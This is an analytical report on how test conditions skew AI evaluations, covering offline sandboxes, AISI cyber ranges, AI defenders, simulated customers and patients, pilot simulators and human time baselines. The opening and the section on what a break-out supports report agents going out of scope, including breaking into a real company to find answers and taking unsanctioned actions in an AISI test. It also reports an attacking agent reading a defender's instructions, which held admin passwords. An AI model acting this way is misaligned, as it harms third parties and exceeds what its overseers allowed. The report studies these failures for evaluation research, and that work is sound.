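The break-in was an extreme case of looking up the answers. The agents in Han and colleagues' study opened public pages, while these agents broke into a company that they thought might have the solutions. Cutting the connection prevents answer lookup only if the agent can't restore the connection. This matters most for models with strong hacking skills, which are the models that security tests are designed to find.

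### What a failure, a success and a break-out each support

When an agent fails a task without internet access, we can conclude that it didn't solve the task with what was in the sandbox. We can conclude little about how it would do online, unless the missing connection made no difference. Logs can help to separate a spurious failure, such as one caused by a blocked download, from a real one. But a log with no attempts to use the network is only weak evidence that the connection didn't matter, because an agent that has been told it is offline may never try.

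An agent's success online is evidence that an agent with internet access could get that result at that time. That is enough for some purposes; someone who wants a working program doesn't much care whether the agent wrote it or found it, as long as they can legally use it. To draw conclusions about problems nobody has solved yet, the tester also has to check that the agent didn't find the solution online. The tester can read the pages the agent opened or use a question with no published answer. The NeurIPS experiment used the second method.

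A success outside the intended scope doesn't count as a success at the task. If an agent took an ExploitGym solution from Hugging Face, we would not know whether it could have found the solution itself. Scoring the run as zero would also be misleading, because the agent might have solved the task by the intended route. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions in AISI's test were not needed to complete the task. Such a run leaves the tested ability unknown, so testers should report it separately from passes and failures.

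The same run can still be strong evidence of a different ability. Because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, there is no need to extrapolate from a mock network to conclude that they could. The evidence about their propensity to go out of scope is weaker. These agents were working on hacking tasks, without the usual safeguards and sometimes with faulty instructions. The incidents therefore show that they will sometimes go out of scope under such conditions, but not how often a customer's agent would do so while booking a flight.

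## How budgets and defenders change the results of simulated network attacks

A cyber range is a mock computer network for practising or testing attack and defence. An AI agent's score on a range can be too low if the testers stop it early, and too high if nobody defends the network. Both errors affect scores on AISI's ranges.

AISI's earlier security tests were mostly exercises like those in InterCode and Cybench, in which the solver looks for a hidden string. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) points out that such exercises have few false leads, rarely include monitoring for intruders, and usually make every computer visible to every other. He would probably want to check first whether an agent can avoid detection. He suspects that good cyber ranges are scarce partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

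AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from reconnaissance to complete control. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network. AISI measures the average number of steps the agent completes per run.

Because the steps form a chain, an agent that fails at one step never attempts those that depend on it. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, failed to complete Cooling Tower in April 2026, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a similar problem with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11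 of The Last Ones and then stalled. The step count doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

### What a larger budget buys

Testers usually limit the number of tokens an agent can use in a run. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge for them. AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the agent needs more money to get this improvement, but no extra skill.

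In the paper, progress rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. If the pattern continued, it would average about 22 steps with a billion tokens. But the model might reach a step that it can't complete with any number of tokens, and its average would then stop rising.

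A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. Few criminals would abandon an attack on a company after spending so little, so a score measured with this token limit probably understates what they could achieve on the same network.

The cost of a run also varies between models under the same token limit. The same number of tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another downloadable model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek. Equal token limits are reasonable for comparing how efficiently models use text, but someone worried about attackers with $85 to spend should compare models at equal cost.

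AISI deliberately sets a low limit of 2.5 million tokens on its shorter security tasks so that it can compare models from different years. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newest models succeed so often without the limit that nobody can estimate how long a task has to be before they start to fail. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a low limit can hide some of the progress between them.

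### Fourteen hours or twenty

AISI's paper estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones. AISI's later *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates 20 hours and does not explain the change.

The number of steps an agent completes is a poor measure of how much work it has done. The best run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for all 32, so the run did about 43% of the work. If all 32 steps would really take 20 hours, and the extra time all belongs to the last ten, the run did 30% of the work.

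The difference between 14 and 20 hours has less effect on forecasts. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from 14-hour to 20-hour tasks takes 4.7 × log₂(20/14), or about 2.4 months. AISI bases this trend on its shorter tasks rather than on the ranges, but many of those task lengths are estimates too. It timed people on just over a third of the tasks and has only a few human results for the six longest.

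### What AISI concluded from the completed attacks

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts in April 2026. A newer version completed it in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were getting almost to the end of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

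With ten attempts each, the rise from three completions to six could easily be due to chance. The Cooling Tower completions are stronger evidence of something new, because no model had completed that range before.

AISI notes that both ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alert. From the first completed runs, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has given it network access. It declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

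The evidence supports this narrow conclusion. Some real companies have small, neglected networks that nobody watches, so the lack of defenders in the simulation makes little difference for them. The words "at least" are also justified, because the model was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit. For a company with a competent security team, the score is neither a lower nor an upper bound, since a larger budget might have helped the model and a defender might have stopped it.

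AISI also expected that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the best models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders.

### Zero Energy, a range with locks but no guards

In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers gave it much stronger security controls and did not build in a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-5.6 Sol had come close to finishing The Last Ones, an easier range, so that range could barely have shown this difference between the models.

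Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. At the usual 95% confidence level, 12 successes out of 12 rule out success rates below about 78% on this simulated network.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

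Zero Energy ran automatic protection software on its machines, but it had no security team, human or AI, to notice an attack and respond. It differed from a real company in several other ways, not all of which made the attack easier.

| Difference from a real company network | Probable effect on the test |
|---|---|
| No security team | Too easy |
| One of Windows' built-in protections switched off | Too easy |
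| A set-up error that gave the agent extra access at the start | Too easy |
| No internet connection | Too hard |
| No old or neglected systems | Too hard |
| No employees using the network | Either, since an attacker can deceive employees and they can report an attacker |

AISI switched off the Windows protection because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Ghanem had recommended nesting machines this way in 2025 because it lets testers imitate a company network more closely than simpler set-ups do. A technique that makes one part of a simulation more realistic can therefore make another part less realistic.

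AISI ran all the Zero Energy tests without internet access, unlike the 122 runs covered by its earlier incident report. It also switched off the developer's safeguards against misuse, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with these models.

AISI treats the result as a minimum for the models' abilities, and says that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve it. That is reasonable for attacks on this network, apart from the advantage that the set-up error gave the models. But the models could do worse against a company whose staff would respond to the attack.

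Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on computer security, similarly said that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the range may be more secure than many live networks. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. This judgement relies on the centre's own knowledge of how poorly many companies protect themselves, which the test did not measure.

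### AI agents on both sides

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) added an AI agent to defend the simulated network, whereas AISI's ranges have no active defender. The paper reports that an attacking agent achieved 41–100% of its objectives on undefended networks and 0–55% against AI defenders.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in all the defended tests. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. In the two larger exercises, the defender knew the layout of the network, had the administrators' passwords and started half an hour before the attacker.

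| Exercise | Taken with no defender | Taken with an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, 60 minutes | 6 of 6 targets | 4 with one machine defended, 0 with all defended |
| 30 machines, 60 minutes | 20 of 30 targets | 18 to 21 with one machine defended, 0 with all defended |
| Company network, no time limit | 11 of 13 machines | 6 against Opus 4.6, 11 against alias2-mini |
| Two linked organisations, no time limit | All of the roughly 15 machines | 0 against either model |

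The 0–55% range leaves out some of these results. With only one machine defended, the attacker still reached 60–70% of its targets, and against alias2-mini it took 11 of the 13 machines on the company network. The 55% is also a little misleading because it is the six machines the attacker took as a share of the 11 it had taken without a defender, not of the 13 on the network. In that same session the attacker also gained control of the accounts for the whole company network, although the defender made this take about 12 hours instead of four.

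The complete victories on the smaller networks have a different weakness. On the 30-machine network, the defenders won by making every server unreachable. A real company that did this would keep out the intruder, but also its staff and customers. The simulation contained no staff or customers, so defenders were not penalized for outages, just as attackers in AISI's ranges were not penalized for easily detected activity.

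One-hour sessions are also short for an attack. The median successful run on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 times as long. Even with no defender, the attacker in these sessions needed 22 minutes on one network and 29 on the other to reach its first target, so a defender that holds out for the remaining half hour may have prevented the attack or only slowed it.

### How much the defenders changed

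The larger exercises had no time limit, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran each combination of attacker and defender only once. For the company network, they compared the defended session with the better of two undefended ones. In the other undefended session, workstation crashes hindered the attacker, and it took six machines, the same number as against the Opus 4.6 defender. The crashes mean the comparison isn't clean, but the number of machines taken varies a lot even without a defender.

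The result for the two linked organisations has a similar problem. Taking over both without opposition required about 48 hours of work over several sessions, and the first session, which lasted about four hours, yielded only three machines. The defended sessions lasted less than seven hours.

The alias2-mini defender did little that could have stopped the attack on these organisations. It put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of on the organisations' firewalls, and it watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached. The attacker still took nothing, and the researchers attribute this mainly to strong passwords and other existing protections. There is stronger evidence that the Opus 4.6 defender stopped the attack, since it detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. But without repeated sessions, we can't tell how often the attacker would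 have failed in seven hours without a defender.

The attacker was also unusually easy to catch. It set off thousands of alerts, even though the researchers had told it to work quietly. They acknowledge that their tests probably overestimate how well the defenders detect intruders. A quieter attacker might do better than these scores suggest.

Adding a defender can make a simulation easier to attack. During development, the attacking and defending agents shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained the administrators' passwords. The researchers later put the agents on separate machines.

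Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company behind alias2-mini, which benefits if small models appear to be good defenders. Others work for CYBER RANGES, which sells the kind of exercise used in the larger tests and benefits if customers want more elaborate ranges. The researchers also publish results that hurt their case, including that alias2-mini locked itself out of its own computer four hours into the company exercise. But their summary emphasises how quickly it detected the attacker in that exercise and omits that it then lost 11 machines. An independent group could settle much of this by repeating each of the larger exercises a dozen times, with and without defenders, for the same number of hours.

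### ARTEMIS and ten human testers

Testers can avoid some of these problems by using a real network and comparing the agent with people. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that ARTEMIS, a system of several cooperating AI agents, outperformed nine of ten human professionals in a search for security weaknesses on a live university network of about 8,000 machines.

A network of that size contains the old systems and everyday users that Zero Energy lacked. People also attempted the same work, so the comparison doesn't depend on an estimate of whether a task takes a person 14 hours or 20. However, ten people are a small sample. If they were randomly selected professionals, beating nine of them would be consistent with outperforming anywhere from about 56% of the profession to nearly all of it.

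ARTEMIS's ranking above nine professionals also doesn't show how well it or they would do against defenders. An organisation that agrees to a security test may let the testers continue where it would have cut off an intruder. This could help the agent and the people equally, so the ranking could be correct even if a security team that was free to respond would have stopped all of them on the first day.

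## Whether simulated customers and patients behave like real ones

Many tests of customer-service agents use a second language model to play the customer, and other tests use simulated patients. These simulated customers and patients tend to be more polite, better organised and more persistent than real ones, which can change how well the agent appears to do.

### How a language model plays a customer

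Tau-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set in an airline. For each task, the model playing the customer gets a written instruction that the agent can't see. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which the customer has placed an order for more than $1,160 but has only $1,131 of credit left on their card. The customer wants to split the payment between two cards. If that isn't possible, they ask about cancelling the most expensive item, then about switching everything to cheaper versions, and finally about cancelling the order.

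The prompt also tells the model to reveal information gradually and not to make things up. The model and the agent exchange messages until the model sends a stop signal to indicate that the customer's goal has been met. A program then checks whether the shop's database is in the expected state and whether the agent gave the customer all the information the task required.

Testers use simulated customers because real people are expensive, slow and hard to standardise. With simulated customers, a developer can rerun all 165 conversations after every change to the agent. But Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that the instructions given to a simulated customer also fix what the customer wants. A simulated customer told to return a lamp can't decide halfway through that the return isn't worth the trouble.

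### People in the same role

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which 451 people played the customer. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, always with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and when it asked which order the purifier was in, the person answered "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", said it couldn't remember the order number, and later thanked the agent for its help. The person needed eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o. The agent caused some of this difference, because it found GPT-4o's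 order immediately but got an authentication error when the person gave the same name and ZIP code.

Zhou and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a pattern, which also appears in their counts.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Include a polite expression, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
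| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher when most of the general-purpose models played the user, reaching 77.8% with one of them. It was lower than with people when the user was played by any of four models that developers had specially trained to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the four models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. One of them sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

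The researchers kept only the conversations in which another model, GPT-5, judged that the participant had played the part properly. This filter removed careless work, but it may also have removed some realistically confused customers. The agent might have scored even lower with them included.

Simulated customers can also rate the agent after a conversation. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it scored the agent as more humanlike than they did, by more than one step on a three-step scale. Its overall score was higher by 18% of the scale, or about 0.7 points on a scale of 1 to 5. But it was slightly less likely than the participants to judge that the agent had completed the task.

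The participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench's automatic check had marked as failures, so the 63.6% score doesn't measure how many customers were satisfied. Because the check was the same for people and simulators, the comparison between them is more reliable than either score.

Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that faults in the tasks, the simulated users and the scoring compound. If these stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of a test's validity, the whole test preserves 42%. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, not a theorem. The 42% describes how much we can learn from the test. The score might still be about right if a lenient simulated customer raises it about as much as a strict check lowers it.

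### Which tasks the simulators got wrong

Seshadri and colleagues first compared simulators by keeping GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 shop tasks and changing only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could easily mistake that difference of nearly 9 percentage points for an improvement in the agent. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agent did better with Sonnet 4.5 because that model was better at playing the customer or because it had seen tau-bench's tasks in training.

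They then recruited people in four countries. To get tasks of varying difficulty, they had run the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and had picked three tasks at which the agent never succeeded, three at which it succeeded once, and so on up to five times. The average simulated success rate on these 18 tasks was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

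The difference between 50% and 45.2% is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from the way the researchers selected them. An agent with a 20% chance of success will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 33%). Some of the tasks that scored 0% were therefore probably possible with a simulated customer too, and more runs could only have raised their scores. The selection doesn't explain the overestimate on the moderate tasks, because a score based on five runs can be too high or too low. But with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could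 have a large effect.

The results are compatible with those from Carnegie Mellon, since in both studies the agent did worse overall with people than with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues used all 165 tasks, and their agent succeeded on most of them in simulation, so the tasks on which simulation was too pessimistic probably had little effect on the overall result. On a harder benchmark, or with a weaker agent, the agent might do worse with the same simulators than with people.

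The match between simulated and human results also depended on who the people were. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The rate for the white Americans was almost identical to the simulated 50%, but when compared at each level of difficulty, their rates and the simulated ones differed by an average of 11.7 points.

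These participants were themselves imitating customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. A participant who overlooks a request in the script fails the task, but a real customer is less likely to forget why they contacted the shop. The agent's scores with human participants may therefore understate how well it would do with real customers.

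### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

Chen used sales records instead of role-play. The records came from a Chinese matchmaking service where parents look for partners for their adult children. An AI agent had held 2,790 sales conversations with these parents, and the parent paid in 793 of them. Chen could therefore distinguish between sounding like a customer and making decisions like one.

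In the main test, Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points each and asked Claude to write the parent's next message, given a profile of the real parent and everything said so far. Another prompted model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying, from resisting to deciding. For parents who never bought, it classified 25.1% of the real messages as resisting but only 13.5% of the simulated ones, and 21.9% of the real messages as considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. For example, one real parent wrote "Busy" at a point where the simulated parent asked "How much?"

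Chen describes the simulated buyers as nearly perfect because, on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding), they were on average only 0.09 points keener than real buyers, while simulated non-buyers were 0.40 points keener than real non-buyers. However, simulated buyers were considering a purchase in 46.6% of messages, compared with 33.7% for real buyers, so simulated customers in both groups were too interested in buying.

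The error was also much larger after some sales tactics than others. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers and 75.2% of simulated ones were considering a purchase. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. Training an agent against this simulator could therefore teach it to pitch too much.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or perfunctory. Simulated non-buyers were now only 0.10 too keen, but simulated buyers were 0.19 too reluctant, so the difference between the groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to lose interest without learning which customers should, and that prompting can't solve the problem.

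This conclusion depends on a standard that no simulator could meet. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations with the agent, but one is about to write "busy" and leave, and the other is about to ask the price and buy. The best possible simulator would give each answer half the time, so it would seem too keen compared with the parent who left and too reluctant compared with the one who bought. Chen found this pattern with the new prompt. Chen replies that the simulator has the same conversation to go on as the real parent, but the parent also knows things that aren't in it, such as what their child thinks of the idea.

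A fairer test is whether the errors average out over all customers. The average error, weighted by the real proportions of buyers and non-buyers, fell from about 0.31 with the original prompt to about 0.02 with the new one. The new prompt may therefore have worked quite well, at least for the next message, but Chen did not test whole simulated conversations, in which small errors could build up.

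A different prompt was less successful. Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11% on the same tasks. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the model's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

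Chen recommends treating success rates with simulated customers as upper bounds. This may be reasonable for sales, where the simulated customers showed too much interest, but the results on Seshadri and colleagues' hardest tasks suggest that these rates aren't reliable upper bounds for customer service in general.

### Medical advice from models that know the answer

A simulated patient also has to describe symptoms and decide what to do with the advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much these steps matter with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant imagined a medical situation written by doctors, named the conditions that might explain it, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever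 they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Neither result for people using the models was better than the control group's, and the control group was significantly better at naming conditions.

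Accuracy fell at two points. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out important information. Participants then often left the relevant condition out of their answers, which is understandable because only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct.

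The researchers repeated the experiment with language models in place of the human participants. The simulated patients did better than people and varied less, and their results correlated only weakly with the human ones. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were no better at predicting how people did. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

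These models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. The participants also weren't ill, and somebody with a real headache might describe it more fully than somebody reading about one, or might be too unwell to type much. The experiment is still strong evidence against using a model's medical knowledge, or its success with simulated patients, to predict how much it will help the public.

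### Can a simulator with the wrong scores still rank agents?

As with robot simulators, a developer choosing between two versions of an agent may not need accurate success rates. Software engineer Spurthi Tallam argues in Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* that a simulator can help with this choice even if it doesn't behave like real customers, as long as the version that does better in simulation reliably does better in real conversations too.

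Chen's figures offer some support for this defence. Chen divided the sales agent's messages into six tactics, including pitching, reassuring and answering objections. The order of the tactics is the same for real and simulated customers when they are ranked by how many customers were then considering a purchase, and also when they are ranked by how many were resisting. However, the simulator was continuing real conversations, and customers who have just raised an objection will probably be more resistant whether they or the simulator write their next message. The rankings might not match if the conversations were simulated from the start.

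Other support comes from comparing simulated users' ratings with human ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) does this for AI assistants in maths tutoring and document writing. Simulators given profiles of the users produced ratings closer to the human ones, but writing more like the users did not always bring the ratings closer. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that, across 909 conversations, specially trained simulators' ratings correlated better with human ratings than prompted simulators' ratings did. But these simulators rated conversations that people had already had, so the result doesn't show whether they would rank agents correctly after talking to the agents themselves.

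The main argument against the defence is that a simulator's error can depend on what the agent does. Suppose a pushier version of a sales agent interests more customers but drives more of them away. A simulator like Chen's, with the original prompt, would exaggerate the interest and understate the resistance, so the pushier version could score higher in simulation even if real customers bought more from the other one. The vending-machine simulation had a similar fault, since its customers never asked for discounts.

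Bean and colleagues' results show how a ranking of models might change when people are involved. When given the full scenario, Command R+ named a relevant condition less often than the other two models, but in conversations with participants it named one more often than either. However, the differences in the conversations are small enough to be due to chance, and this comparison doesn't involve simulated patients.

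Neither tau-bench study can answer the question, because in each one people talked to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated some of the simulated conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but they were ranking the simulated customers from most to least human-like, not comparing the agents. The order was much the same with both agents.

They recommend comparing many agents with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the ranking holds. The number of conversations this requires depends on how close the agents' success rates are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 75%, testers would need about 150 independent conversations with each agent. For a difference between 60% and 65%, they would need about 1,500, roughly three times as many as people had with the one agent in the Carnegie Mellon study.

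## What test conditions do to conclusions about people

Test conditions can mislead us about people as well as AI systems. Pilots and doctors practise on simulators that differ from real working conditions, and the programmers whose speed serves as a standard for AI systems are often timed on code they have never seen. Aviation researchers have measured for decades how much simulator practice helps pilots fly real aircraft.

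### How much flying time a simulator saves

A flight school buys a simulator so that its students need less time in an aircraft. The transfer effectiveness ratio is the aircraft hours saved divided by the simulator hours spent. If five hours in a simulator cut a student's aircraft training from ten hours to seven, the ratio is (10 − 7)/5 = 0.6.

In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) measured this ratio at the University of Illinois. They randomly assigned beginners to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a Link trainer, a mock cockpit that stays on the ground, alongside their flying lessons. They then recorded how many hours the students who passed the final flight check had flown by that point.

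| Trainer hours | Average aircraft hours | Aircraft hours saved | Ratio | Saved per additional trainer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved more than five hours of flying, but each of the last four saved only about ten minutes. A simulator's ratio of flying hours saved to trainer hours therefore depends on how long students train in it. With an instructor, the trainer cost $16 an hour and the aircraft $22, so another hour in the trainer was worth paying for only if it saved at least 0.73 hours of flying (16/22). Povenmire and Roscoe estimate that an extra trainer hour stopped saving that much between the fourth and fifth hours.

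These averages include only the students who passed: 13 of 14 in the three-hour group but 10 of 17 in the eleven-hour group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but if the amount of trainer time affected who passed, the averages describe different kinds of students. The course timetable also limited how early or late a student could take the final check. The researchers therefore also estimated when each student had reached a fixed standard of flying. By that measure, the savings were about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

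The same model of trainer had apparently worked better in 1969, when eleven hours in it saved eleven hours of flying. This difference could also be due to chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspect that the instructors had lost enthusiasm for machines that kept breaking down. If so, the ratio partly measures how the instructors used the trainer.

### Useful simulators that look nothing like the job

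A simulator can be useful for training without looking realistic. Taylor, Lintern and colleagues (1997), in *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of Personal Computer-Based Aviation Training Devices*, tested a desktop computer with a 20-inch screen and attached flight controls. Students who practised on it needed 15% to over 40% less aircraft time or practice for some exercises in flying by instruments. For other exercises, they needed the same amount or up to 25% more. The savings were generally substantial when an exercise introduced a new task, perhaps because a cheap screen is good enough for learning a procedure and reading the dials.

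Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared realistic medical simulators with simple ones for skills such as surgery and listening to the heart. Both kinds helped learners, and nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the realistic ones, with average differences of 1% to 2%. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* describes a simple simulator, a chicken breast that doctors use to practise guiding a needle into a blood vessel by ultrasound. It looks nothing like a patient, but it has the physical properties that matter for this exercise.

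*Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* recommends that medical educators stop using the word "fidelity" and ask separately about physical resemblance and "functional task alignment", which is how well the simulator's demands match those of the job. *From Realism to Learner Engagement* (Pico, Evain and colleagues, 2026) still describes the assumption that more realism improves learning as oversimplified.

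Which simulator features matter depends on the learner and the task. *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots*, by Bürki-Cohen and Go, describes two earlier studies of pilots who already knew the aircraft. When the simulator had good visuals, adding motion barely affected their evaluations and did not improve their training. But AVweb's *Simulator Training* describes a study that found motion can help training transfer to a real aircraft, especially for less experienced pilots, though some kinds of motion can make transfer worse.

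A simulator that is good for training may still be a poor test. A doctor can learn to guide a needle by practicing on the chicken breast, but success on it doesn't show that the doctor can treat a patient who is frightened and keeps moving. A high transfer effectiveness ratio shows that practice in a simulator saves flying time, but it doesn't show that the student with the best simulator score will be the best pilot. To show that, researchers would need to compare each student's simulator score with their performance in the air.

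### Whose time counts as human time

A human baseline is the result people achieve on a test, which testers compare with an AI system's result. METR's time horizons depend on such baselines because an agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the agent completes in 50% of attempts.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains how METR set these lengths. METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience and timed over 800 attempts at tasks lasting from seconds to many hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to very long times. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

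The people METR timed knew the field but not the particular task. To find out how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the code's regular maintainers on a small set of real tasks from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, so a task that takes a contractor an hour would take a maintainer about 3 to 12 minutes.

The AI agents did about as well on these jobs as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. We should therefore not expect an agent with a one-hour time horizon to do an hour of a maintainer's work. The right comparison is the contractor for a company that would otherwise hire an outsider, and the maintainer for a company that wants to replace its own staff.

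The choice of baseline can also affect how fast progress appears to be. For SWE-bench Verified, people estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. Time horizons based on these estimates doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think this may be partly because the estimates were too short for the easiest tasks, which would make older, weaker models look worse than they were and exaggerate the improvement since then.

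Other features of a baseline can make people look faster than they are. On METR's longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the average time excludes the failures. If slower people are more likely to give up, the average comes from a faster group than the one METR hired.

Human times can still be useful for comparing tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that the time a task takes people is a good guide overall to how difficult it is for AI systems, though the relationship is irregular between about 2 and 30 minutes. Contractor times could therefore put tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty even if contractors take many times longer than a maintainer would.

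### Other conditions that hold people back

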